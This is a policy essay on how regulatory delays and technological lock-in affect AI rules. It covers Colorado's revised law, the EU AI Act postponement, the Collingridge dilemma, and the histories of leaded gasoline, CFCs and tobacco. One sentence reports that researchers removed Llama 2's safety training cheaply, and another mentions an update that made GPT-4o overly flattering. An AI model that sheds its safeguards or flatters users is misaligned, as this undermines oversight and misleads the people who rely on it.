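| Informing customers | Notice that AI is making an important decision, plus the main reasons for an unfavorable one | Notice, plus a description of an unfavorable decision and the software's role in it within 30 days |
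| Challenging a decision | Right to correct data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible | Right to correct data and to request human review where "commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general | Attorney general, who until 2030 must usually give companies 60 days to fix a violation |

Both laws let people find out about a bad decision and contest it, but only the old one also required companies to check for discrimination beforehand. Under the new law, a rejected job applicant may learn that software ranked the applications and ask a person to look again, but probably won't find out whether the software ranked women lower in general, which an impact assessment might have revealed.

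### What xAI's lawsuit changed in Colorado

The lawsuit was probably not the main reason Colorado weakened its law. Polis objected to the law two years before xAI sued, and Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* reports that the working group's framework became the basis for the new one. The case may have hurried legislators, since StateScoop noted in late April that none had introduced a bill based on the group's draft. But they already had reason to hurry, because their session was about to end and the old law would have taken effect seven weeks later.

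The clearer effect was on enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung's *Minute Order* (2026) bars Colorado from penalizing violations of either law that occur before the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after. The order's wording does not limit this protection to xAI. The company doesn't have to file its request until 28 days after the attorney general adopts final rules. If he adopts them on December 31, 2026, xAI files at the deadline, and the judge takes three months to decide, companies could break the law without penalty until mid-May 2027.

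The lawsuit does not explain all of this gap either. According to LawFuel, Weiser had said he would not enforce the old law or its successor until he finished writing the rules. He was defending a law he had publicly promised to revise, so he had little reason to resist a pause. A lawsuit can delay a law more easily when the official defending the law also wants more time.

Businesses then asked for another extension. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that companies should have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The draft kept the January date, and Weiser offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. The Chamber's complaint had some merit, because companies might see the final rules only days before having to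 follow them. But the rules were late partly because legislators had rewritten the law, as many businesses wanted, so revisions meant to help companies can also give them new reasons to ask for time.

### The EU's postponement of high-risk duties

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who receives public benefits. Companies that sell these systems must manage their risks, check the quality of the training data and make sure that people can oversee the systems.

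In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, publicly asked the European Commission to pause the act for two years. The Commission refused, but on November 19 it proposed postponing the high-risk duties in a package called the Digital Omnibus. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council failed to agree on the text in April 2026 but reached agreement in May.

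The EU published the adopted text, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, on July 24, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It entered into force on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have begun.

| Duties | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
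| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |

Legislators postponed the duties mainly because technical standards were not ready. These standards turn a general duty, such as keeping a system accurate, into tests that a company can run. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that legislators wanted companies to have the standards and guidelines before the duties began. Otherwise, a small manufacturer could pay for one set of tests in 2026 and a different set in 2027.

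Digital rights groups, including the network EDRi, opposed the omnibus as a rollback of people's protections. There is a good case that the missing standards did not justify postponing everything. The standards are voluntary under the AI Act, so a company can show in other ways that it meets the law. Some duties, such as keeping records of how a system performs, depend less on the standards than others do. The act also lets the Commission write its own specifications if the standards bodies are late.

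The delay may also have lasting effects. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The Commission proposed moving that cutoff along with the start date, which would give companies 16 more months to sell hiring software that may never have to comply.

Although the omnibus weakened some rules, it also banned AI that generates sexual images of people without their consent and gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Developers of general-purpose models must still document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Tech Jack Solutions confirmed after the May agreement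 that these duties and their enforcement date would stay the same.

The duties on general-purpose models could go ahead partly because they relied on a code of practice rather than on the missing standards. The Commission published the code in July 2025, about ten weeks after its deadline and only three weeks before the duties began. The duties still started on schedule, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. The EU could have done something similar for high-risk systems by starting the duties on time and postponing only the penalties.

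### Telling a needed extension from a strategic one

A company that needs more time should be able to say what is missing and why each postponed duty depends on it. An employer may need a standard to measure bias in hiring software, but it doesn't need one to tell applicants that it uses the software. If it asks to postpone both duties, the missing standard is probably not its only reason. The European companies' letter of July 2025 asked for a pause in the rules for general-purpose models as well as those for high-risk systems, although the code of practice for general-purpose models was about to appear.

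It also matters whether the regulated companies control what is missing when a law is postponed. Colorado's businesses could not write the attorney general's rules, but American carmakers chose the detachable belts that undermined the 1977 rule, and NHTSA relied on them to say how soon they could comply. Companies have some control over the European standards, because their experts help write them. That is a reason to examine why the standards are late, but it isn't evidence that anyone slowed them down.

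A company's preparation is better evidence of whether it intends to comply than its statements are. A company that has tested its product, trained its staff and run into a specific obstacle probably wants to comply, while one that has done nothing since the law passed may be hoping that it will never take effect. This test is less reliable when legislators have announced that they will rewrite the law, as Colorado's leaders did within a month of the signing, because a sensible company would then wait, whatever it thought of the law.

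Besides its twelve-month proposal, the Chamber suggested phasing in Colorado's duties, starting with human review. A phased start is easier to justify than a blanket delay because people get some protection in the meantime. But the same letter asked Weiser to narrow several of the duties, and a longer wait would give businesses more time to press for that.

Governments can also make extensions less useful to companies that only want delay by postponing only the duties that depend on unfinished work. Choosing a new date is harder. The Commission first proposed that the high-risk duties begin some months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, with a final deadline in case they never were. This would have spared companies from complying without standards, but it would also have rewarded anyone who slowed the standards down. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. If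 the standards are ready by December 2027 and companies still ask for more time, it will be harder to believe that missing standards were the main obstacle.

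## How products become hard to restrict

Legislators who postpone a rule often find it harder to impose later, because companies have built more factories and people have come to rely on the product. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, a society can change it easily but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, he wrote, control has become "costly and slow." Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

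Collingridge's main example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time the pollution was obvious, decades later, those changes were hard to make.

The dilemma is a tendency with many exceptions. A new product can be dangerous in a familiar way. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that even a disruptive invention "does not disrupt the periodic table," so regulators can often predict the effects of its fumes. How well people can predict a product's effects also varies. Croy notes that people in 1990 could forecast the effects of electric cars much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of gasoline cars.

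A company that wants to delay regulation can use both halves of the dilemma. It can argue at first that the evidence is too weak to justify a rule, and later that too many people depend on the product. Products can become hard to restrict for several reasons, and whether the second argument is true depends on which ones apply.

### Money already spent

Suppose a company plans a $10 billion factory that will earn $11 billion in today's money, after running costs. A ban before construction costs the company its expected profit of $1 billion. A ban on the day the factory opens costs it $11 billion, minus the resale value of the building and machines. The company therefore has up to eleven times as much reason to fight the later ban. If it borrowed the money, its lenders have a reason to fight too.

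Old equipment is also cheap to keep. If an existing coal plant costs $35 per unit of electricity to run, and a new wind farm would cost $45 per unit including construction, the owner will keep burning coal. This is true even if a new coal plant would cost $80 per unit and nobody would build one today.

This kind of lock-in fades as equipment wears out. Governments can also avoid it by applying a rule only to new equipment. The EU's AI Act, for example, exempts many high-risk systems already on the market. But such exemptions give companies a reason to build as much as they can before the rule takes effect.

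### Products that improve as more people adopt them

Some products become more useful as they spread, which economists call increasing returns to adoption. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and people may drive on either side of the road. If one side gets far enough ahead by chance, everyone ends up driving on it, and paying a few drivers to switch would then achieve nothing.

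W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) gives a numerical example in which people choose one at a time between technologies A and B, and the benefit of each depends on how many people have already chosen it.

| People who have already chosen it | Benefit of A | Benefit of B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

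The first person gets 10 from A and 4 from B, so they choose A. That makes A slightly better for the second person, who chooses it too. After 100 people have chosen A, the next person gets 20 from A but still 4 from B, although B would be worth 34 if the first 100 had chosen it. At the start, a tax of just over 6 on A would have made people choose B, but after 100 adoptions the tax has to be more than 16.

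If people have different tastes, both technologies can survive for a while. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a short mathematical summary, shows that A wins for good once even the people who naturally prefer B start choosing A. If those people value B's features at 5 more than A's, and each additional user adds 0.1 to a technology's benefit, they start choosing A once it leads by more than 50 users.

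The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, doubt that markets often get stuck with an inferior product. Buyers who expect a better product to catch on may choose it from the start, and a company that owns it can subsidize its first customers and profit later. They also dispute a standard example, the claim that Sony's Betamax video recorder lost to VHS despite being better. Betamax had the US market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS overtook it within months of arriving, largely because VHS tapes could record for longer.

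Their objection is less persuasive when a product injures people who don't buy it. If B is safer for bystanders, its owner can't charge them for the extra safety, so the owner has less to gain from subsidizing B. A product can also become locked in because it is the best one available for its users, which makes it hard to restrict even if it harms other people.

### Dependence and political support

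People who rely on a product often let the alternatives disappear, as when a town where everyone drives closes its bus line. Collingridge thought technologies become entrenched mainly through this kind of dependence, because changing one technology means changing many others.

A successful product also gains political supporters, because its makers employ people, pay taxes and have shareholders. Parson observes that the benefits of a new technology tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are usually delayed and spread across everyone. For example, workers know when a rule could close their factory, but people don't know that the same rule would keep them from getting cancer in twenty years.

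But growth can make some rules easier to pass. Parson found that when people understand how a product does harm, advocates of regulation often lose "the first round or two" and win later. As sales rise, the harm becomes too large to dismiss, and engineers find cheaper ways to reduce it. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Regulating late only works if the damage is reversible, as Parson acknowledges, and if people can clean up the product instead of giving it up.

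### Fossil energy

All of these causes apply to fossil fuels. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argued that industrial economies had become locked into fossil fuels because technology and institutions developed together and reinforced each other. He called the result a "Techno-Institutional Complex." For example, US fuel taxes help pay for roads, which encourage people to drive and buy more fuel. Unruh argued that such arrangements hold back cleaner technologies despite their apparent economic advantages.

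Researchers measure part of this lock-in as committed emissions, the carbon dioxide that existing equipment will release if its owners keep using it as usual. In a 2019 paper in *Nature*, Tong and colleagues estimated that the world's existing power plants, factories, vehicles and other energy equipment would emit about 658 billion tonnes. Future Earth's *Global Carbon Budget* (2025) estimated that the world could emit another 170 billion tonnes and still limit warming to 1.5°C. The two figures have different starting dates, so some of the 658 billion tonnes has already been emitted, and countries have built more plants since. Even so, the gap is so large that meeting the target would require closing a lot of equipment early or capturing its emissions.

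The term "committed emissions" is slightly misleading, because owners can close a plant whenever they like. Tong and colleagues gave a range of 226 to 1,479 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on how long people keep the equipment and how heavily they use it. Closing plants early is expensive, and the total cost grows with each new plant. A government that had limited new coal plants thirty years ago would now have fewer owners to compensate and fewer mining towns to worry about.

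### Ride-hailing

Companies can also entrench a product on purpose. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title term for businesses whose plans depend on changing the law. Their summary for the Oxford Law Blogs (2017) describes three techniques: operating in legal gray areas or breaking the law and asking forgiveness later, trying to grow "too big to ban" before regulators act, and turning customers into a political force.

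Uber and Lyft started in many US cities without taxi licenses, arguing that taxi rules didn't apply to them. In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of ride-hailing cars. Uber added a "de Blasio" view to its app that showed customers long waits and let them email the city to object. The city dropped the plan within weeks and did not impose a limit until 2018.

Popularity with customers did not always protect ride-hailing companies from local rules. In May 2016, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million asking voters in Austin, Texas, to replace the city's rules, which included fingerprint checks for drivers. They lost and stopped operating there. A year later the state passed a law that overrode, or preempted, local ride-hailing rules, and both companies returned. The National League of Cities counted 37 states with this kind of preemption in 2017 and 41 in 2018.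 The tobacco industry took much longer to get preemption in fewer states.

Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, studied Uber in cities, state legislatures and courts, and concluded that Uber's politics did not fit existing models of regulation. Uber first disregarded the old rules and then largely prevailed when governments wrote new ones. In their account, customers and drivers had little independent power and mattered mostly when Uber or the taxi companies took up their cause.

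Taxi regulations in many cities had kept competitors out and fares high, so not all of this was evasion of safety rules. Customers had good reasons to prefer the new service, and state laws set some requirements, such as insurance and background checks. But within about five years of the service's arrival, cities had lost the chance to decide for themselves.

Pollman and Barry think the strategy works best for well-funded companies that can grow quickly and appeal to customers at all income levels. AI companies fit that description, though most had no licensing rule to ignore. The closest parallel is copyright. Companies trained models on books and articles without asking the owners, and hundreds of millions of people were using the models before courts had settled whether the training was legal.

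### AI investment

Data centers are the largest sunk cost in AI. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors they expected to spend a combined total of roughly $500 billion that year on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. The industry borrows some of its money. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025, and pension funds and insurers that hold such bonds also have a stake in AI's growth.

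Investment in data centers doesn't make every AI product equally hard to restrict. A data center can run many different models, so forcing a company to withdraw one would barely reduce the building's value. A limit on total computing power, however, would leave some of that capacity idle. Chips lose much of their value within a few years, while the buildings and grid connections can last for decades. A company that must keep buying new chips therefore has less to lose from a limit announced several years ahead than a company still paying off a coal plant.

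Increasing returns are weaker for chatbots than for roads or telephones. A chatbot doesn't become much more useful to one person because their neighbors use it. A popular chatbot still benefits its maker, since programmers write software to work with it and sales pay for the next model. These advantages probably do more to entrench the largest companies, and AI in general, than to entrench any particular model.

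### Dependence on AI

OpenAI reported in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. That figure shows how many voters might notice a ban, but it is a poor measure of how much people depend on the product. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes can go back to a cookbook, but a company that has replaced its customer service staff with a chatbot would need time to rehire them.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o and protested, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, so the protests delayed its withdrawal by six months but did not prevent it.

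The US government had a similar experience in February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over their military use. He gave the Defense Department six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court, so the episode is imperfect evidence of how hard the models were to remove. But the six-month deadline suggests that the military could not switch suppliers immediately and that officials thought it could do so fairly soon. Doing the same work without any AI would probably be much harder than changing suppliers.

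Public bodies may also come to depend on a product before they understand it. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) draws this lesson from policing. To build a narrow tool, such as software that predicts burglaries, someone had to define the task and measure the results. A police force can now give the same task to a general-purpose model without doing either. If officers come to rely on it, the force may discover the model's typical mistakes only after reorganizing their work around it. This is the Collingridge dilemma within a single organization, except that the force could avoid the early ignorance by defining the task and measuring the results first.

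Dependence on AI has probably gone furthest in software. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about half of professional developers said they used AI tools every day. A programmer can usually switch from one company's model to another's in an afternoon, but working without any model is harder. This is especially true for a team that has used AI to write programs none of its members fully understands, since it may need AI to maintain them. Skills could also disappear if beginners never learn to do the work that models do for them, though it is too early to know how many people this will affect.

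In all three cases, people seem to depend more on having a capable model than on having a specific one. Rules that remove a dangerous model but leave safer competitors on the market should therefore meet less resistance than rules that remove the whole category.

### Published model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. If a company publishes the weights, people can copy them, and nobody can recall the copies.

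Meta lost control of its LLaMA model in 2023. It offered the weights to approved researchers in late February, and someone posted them publicly about a week later. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies kept circulating. People who have the weights can also remove a model's safeguards. In *BadLlama*, published later that year, Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200.

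Products usually become harder to restrict over time, as a coal plant becomes harder to close when a town grows around it. But once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot recall them, even on the first day and even if hardly anyone uses them. A one-month delay in a rule about publishing weights could therefore matter as much as a ten-year delay, if a company releases a dangerous model during that month.

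After a model has been released for download, governments can still order websites to stop hosting it, forbid companies to sell services based on it, and punish people who use it to commit crimes. These measures would reduce ordinary misuse, but they would do little about a determined group running its own copy, although the largest models need expensive hardware. A model that could help someone make a weapon when it was released can still do so after newer models surpass it.

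Publishing weights also has benefits, including for regulation. Independent researchers can study a published model without asking its maker for data or permission. Customers can run it themselves, which makes them less dependent on a few large companies. For most models, these benefits may well be worth the loss of control. The reasonable approach is to test a model for the most dangerous abilities before publication, since a mistake found later can't be corrected.

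### How locked in AI is

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) warns that market dominance, infrastructure and institutional routines can make a course of development hard or impossible to reverse. As of late 2026, the evidence of such lock-in in AI is stronger for infrastructure and routines than for individual models.

AI companies replace their leading models within months, so a new requirement can cover most of the models people use within about a year, even if it exempts every existing model. By contrast, an American car lasts well over a decade, so a safety rule for new cars takes that long to reach most drivers.

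A company can also change a hosted model, one that runs on its own servers, for everyone at once. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering. xAI took only weeks to remove nudification in Minnesota. Neither company had to find millions of customers and persuade them to bring a product back. In this respect, a hosted model is easier to correct than a car, even if it has a thousand times as many users.

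Routines are harder to assess. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a school can block a website today, but the ban may not change much if teachers have redesigned their courses around AI and students use it at home. This kind of lock-in would remain if any one model were withdrawn.

### Data centers on the ballot

Growth also creates opponents. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a CNBC count of 41 local measures on data centers that voters in ten states decided on November 3, 2026. Voters took the restrictive side in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, where they rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

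The data center measures varied a lot, as Trapnell (2026) shows in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio had 21, and four communities there banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts of power, while five others banned data centers outright. A Wisconsin measure requires voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million. Some of the votes were only advisory, including several of the seven in Illinois.

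Most of the opposition was about data centers' local effects. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) emphasizes utility bills and pollution, which Black environmental organizers had been fighting for years. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds concern about local control. In Texas, the state's support for the industry became an issue. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that a sales tax exemption for data centers was approaching a projected cost of $3.3 billion, and that Senator-elect James Talarico had called for ending it.

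These results are good evidence that an industry doesn't always become safer from regulation as it grows. Ohio already had more than 200 data centers, and in an October poll 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on building more. People who live near a data center bear the noise and may pay more for electricity, while most of the benefits go elsewhere. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the benefits are local and the harms are spread out.

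The votes are weaker evidence about AI as a whole. Communities where opponents had organized were more likely to hold a vote, so the 41 places are not a fair sample of the country. The measures mostly limit new construction and leave existing data centers running. A company refused in one town can build in another, or ask the state to override local bans, as Uber did in Texas. A voter who dislikes a nearby data center may also use a chatbot every day and oppose any limit on it.

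### Which rules get harder with time

The effect of waiting depends on what a rule would take away from people and companies that already have it.

| Kind of rule | As AI spreads | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on a widely used kind of AI | Much harder | Users and employers lose something they rely on |
| Limit on computing power for training | Harder | Expensive data centers stand partly idle |
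| Ban on publishing dangerous models | Too late for models already published | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Safety tests before release | Could go either way | Testing improves, but holding back a product costs more |
| Reporting of tests and incidents | About the same, or easier | The cost is small, and incidents build support |

A limit on training is the clearest case of the dilemma. It would cost companies least before they build the data centers, when the evidence of danger is also weakest. Enforcing the limit may be easier than passing it. Parson credits part of the safety record of nuclear power and aviation to the small number of competent organizations that run them, and only a few companies can afford to train frontier models. Rules on how people use AI are harder to enforce than to pass. Parson lists "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" technological capabilities among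 the hardest risks to manage, and a general-purpose model used in millions of offices fits that description.

The more a model would earn, the more reason a company has to resist a test that delays its release. If a test holds up a release for two months, the company postpones $200 million in sales if the model would earn $100 million a month, and $4 billion if it would earn $2 billion a month. Governments can reduce this cost by letting evaluators start work while the company is still training the model. Testing could also become easier to require over time because the methods improve and companies release new models regularly anyway.

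Reporting requirements don't threaten the investment or take anything away from users, so companies gain few new arguments against them as time passes. They also provide some of the early evidence that regulators lack under the dilemma. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly recommends that public bodies act on the best evidence available, watch the results and revise their controls.

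Collingridge thought control was still possible despite the dilemma. He recommended favoring decisions that let people discover mistakes quickly and undo them cheaply. For example, an agency that adopts AI could keep enough trained staff to work without it for a while, and a company could host a new model for several months before deciding whether to publish the weights. Croy objects that this flexibility costs money, and that nobody can say early on how much of it is worth paying for. An agency that keeps a full staff in reserve gives up most of the savings that made AI attractive. The objection is weaker when the possible mistake is permanent, because even a rough estimate of the danger may justify the expense.

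Collingridge also advised keeping several options available. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that a system of many small units leaves more choices open than one that depends on a few very large ones. An AI market with dozens of developers would make it easier to do without any one of them, but inspectors would have far more companies to watch.

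## What preceded effective regulation in earlier industries

Leaded gasoline, CFCs and cigarettes were all entrenched when governments restricted them. Their makers had fought regulation for years, often successfully. The conditions that preceded those restrictions may help predict when other industries will face effective rules.

A rule is effective if it binds companies, is enforced, and is followed by a measurable fall in exposure or harm. The 1989 asbestos ban fails this test because a court struck down most of it before it could have much effect. Even when harm falls after a rule, the rule may not be the cause, since people may already have been giving up the product.

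### Leaded gasoline and the 1925 conference

In December 1921, researchers at General Motors (GM) found that a lead compound stopped engines from "knocking," which happens when fuel ignites too early. *Ethyl* (Kovarik, 2005) reports that a penny's worth treated a gallon of gasoline. GM, DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed a company to sell the additive and called it Ethyl to avoid the word "lead." In October 1924, workers making the additive at a New Jersey refinery began to hallucinate, and five died within a week. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded gasoline.

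The US Public Health Service held a conference on leaded gasoline on May 20, 1925. Needleman and Gee describe it in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* as a contest over the burden of proof. Several public health scientists wanted the companies to show that leaded gasoline was safe before selling more of it. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public noticed. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some laboratory animals had died.

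The Surgeon General had planned to discuss alternatives to leaded gasoline, but the conference ended after one day without covering them. Industry representatives said there was no practical substitute. Yet in 1921 Thomas Midgley, who led GM's fuel research, had driven to an engineering meeting in a car running on fuel that was 30 percent alcohol. Cost was an obstacle, because Midgley thought alcohol made from farm waste would cost $2 a gallon. But other companies were already selling gasoline blended with alcohol or benzene.

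Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of experts studied 252 drivers, garage workers and others for seven months. In January 1926 the committee found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and asked for more research, which the Public Health Service never did. For about 40 years, the industry paid for nearly all the research on the subject, and its leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, was also Ethyl's medical director. He taught that some lead in the body was natural, and harmless below a certain level.

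### Independent evidence about lead

The geochemist Clair Patterson came to study lead pollution by accident while measuring lead in meteorites to work out the age of the Earth. Lead from clothes, air and even his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he published evidence that typical lead levels in modern people were far above natural levels. He and his colleagues put them at about 600 times the levels in people before the industrial age. Needleman and Gee report that Patterson refused research money from Ethyl and soon lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry's trade association.

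Herbert Needleman looked for harm in children who seemed healthy. Blood tests mostly show recent exposure, so he collected baby teeth, which store lead for years. His 1979 study of more than 2,000 children found lower IQ scores among those with more lead in their teeth. A scientist working with the lead industry accused him of manipulating the data, but Kovarik reports that an EPA advisory council dismissed the charge. Needleman co-wrote the account with Gee, so it is not a neutral source on the importance of his work.

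The first federal limits on leaded gasoline came before his study, in large part because of efforts to reduce other pollutants. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut several of these by 90 percent. GM planned to do this with catalytic converters, but lead ruins them. GM had stopped profiting from the lead additive when it sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, and it now needed unleaded gasoline. The EPA required unleaded gasoline for new cars with converters, starting with the 1975 models.

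The EPA ordered refineries to reduce the lead in leaded gasoline to protect health. Ethyl and DuPont sued, and in 1974 a three-judge appeals panel set the rule aside as "arbitrary and capricious." The full appeals court reversed that decision in 1976, holding that the Clean Air Act let the EPA act as a precaution, without proof of actual harm. By then, the EPA had begun postponing the limits, and they didn't take effect until October 1979.

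### How refiners changed sides

In 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it would review the limits on lead in gasoline, and it was widely expected to weaken them. *Leading the Charge* (Loeb) notes that many refiners that had opposed such limits since the 1920s then opposed weakening them. *The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes the change mostly to competition. Several large refiners had already paid for equipment to make high-octane gasoline with less lead. The smallest refineries could legally use more than three times as much lead per gallon as large ones, so weaker rules would have protected the small refineries' cheaper methods.

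New health evidence also made it hard for the administration to relax the limits on lead in gasoline. In October 1982 the EPA tightened the limits, phased out the exemptions, and closed a loophole. The old limit was an average across leaded and unleaded gasoline, so a refinery could meet a limit of 0.5 grams per gallon by making half its gasoline unleaded and putting one gram of lead in each gallon of the rest. The new limit of 1.1 grams per gallon applied to leaded gasoline alone.

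To make the limit on lead in gasoline easier for small refineries to meet, the EPA let refineries trade lead allowances. Under a limit of 1.1 grams per leaded gallon, a refinery that made 100 million leaded gallons with 0.9 grams in each would be 20 million grams below the limit. It could sell that allowance to a refinery that made the same amount with 1.3 grams in each. Trading let large refiners sell their unused allowances and gave small ones more time to comply, though Newell and Rogers think it probably led to more violations.

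The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986, more than 60 years after the conference. According to the Cry Wolf Project's *Phase Out of Leaded Gasoline*, Congress decided in 1990 that the remaining lead must be removed by 1996.

Needleman and Gee report that the amount of lead used in gasoline halved between 1976 and 1980, and that the average American's blood lead fell by 37 percent. Among children under six, the average fell from 16.5 micrograms per deciliter in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996, according to Kovarik. Food companies also stopped using lead solder in cans during this period, so gasoline rules weren't the only cause of the decline. But lead in the air fell almost exactly in parallel with lead in gasoline.

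### CFCs and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which had about half of US production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and asked legislators to wait two or three years for that research.

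*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how the market for CFC sprays collapsed before the federal government banned most of them in 1978. Oregon had banned the sprays, New York had required labels, and Johnson Wax had announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Good substitutes for this use already existed, including pumps and other gases.

Efforts to restrict the remaining uses then stalled. The EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, but the National Academy of Sciences soon lowered its forecast of ozone loss from about 16 percent to between 2 and 4 percent. DuPont later said that because any loss would be gradual, it had believed "there was time to develop the needed scientific understanding." This was reasonable while forecasts were improving and world production stayed below its 1974 peak. But DuPont also stopped funding its research on substitutes. Its scientists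 had identified several by the late 1970s, but customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs were cheaper.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The finding alarmed the public, although scientists still disagreed about whether CFCs or natural processes had caused it. A lawsuit by an environmental group had put the EPA on a court-supervised timetable for deciding on new rules. In 1986 DuPont's scientists concluded that continued growth in CFC production would significantly damage the ozone layer, and that September the company announced its support for international limits.

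DuPont also had commercial reasons to support an international treaty. The loss of the spray market had left American producers with too much capacity, so CFCs were no longer very profitable. Companies expected to sell substitutes for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and DuPont was well placed to make them. A treaty would also bind its European competitors, which had kept selling CFCs for sprays. *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, reports that DuPont told Congress in 1987 that no crisis demanded "unilateral regulation."

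Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before substitutes for all uses of CFCs were ready. The treaty would freeze CFC production and then cut consumption by 20 percent by mid-1994 and another 30 percent by mid-1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat*. In 1988, company officials said in the newspaper's *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* that replacements for key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. Governments later strengthened the treaty, and rich countries stopped almost all CFC production by 1996. The amount of the main CFCs in the atmosphere has since fallen, and the ozone over Antarctica is expected to return to its 1980 level around 2066, according to a 2022 United Nations assessment.

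*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) warns against describing ozone protection only as governments forcing companies to innovate, because the companies' technological power also shaped what governments could do. The order of events supports that view. DuPont changed its mind partly because it expected regulation, and its support then made a treaty easier to agree.

### Tobacco lawsuits and the 1998 settlement

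For decades, smokers who sued cigarette companies lost. Juries tended to think the smokers had chosen the risk, and the companies spent so much on lawyers that few people could afford to continue. In May 1994 Mississippi tried a different argument, suing to recover what it had spent on medical care for poor residents with smoking-related diseases. The state had not taken the risk itself, and it could afford a long case. Other states then filed similar suits.

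The tobacco industry's internal documents became public at about the same time. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The next month, a researcher at the University of California received thousands of pages from the files of Brown and Williamson. In one document, from 1963, a company lawyer described nicotine as an addictive drug. Minnesota's lawsuit then forced the industry to hand over tens of millions of pages. Unlike the medical evidence, these documents showed what the companies knew while they were publicly casting doubt on the science.

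The tobacco companies also stopped acting together. Liggett, the smallest major company, settled with several states in 1996. In 1997 it admitted that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and gave the states more documents.

In November 1998 the largest tobacco companies settled with the remaining 46 states. They agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising on billboards or with cartoon characters, and close the Tobacco Institute and the research council that had grown out of the industry's 1954 committee. The settlement was a contract that courts could enforce. Companies raised the wholesale price by 45 cents a pack almost at once, so smokers paid much of the cost.

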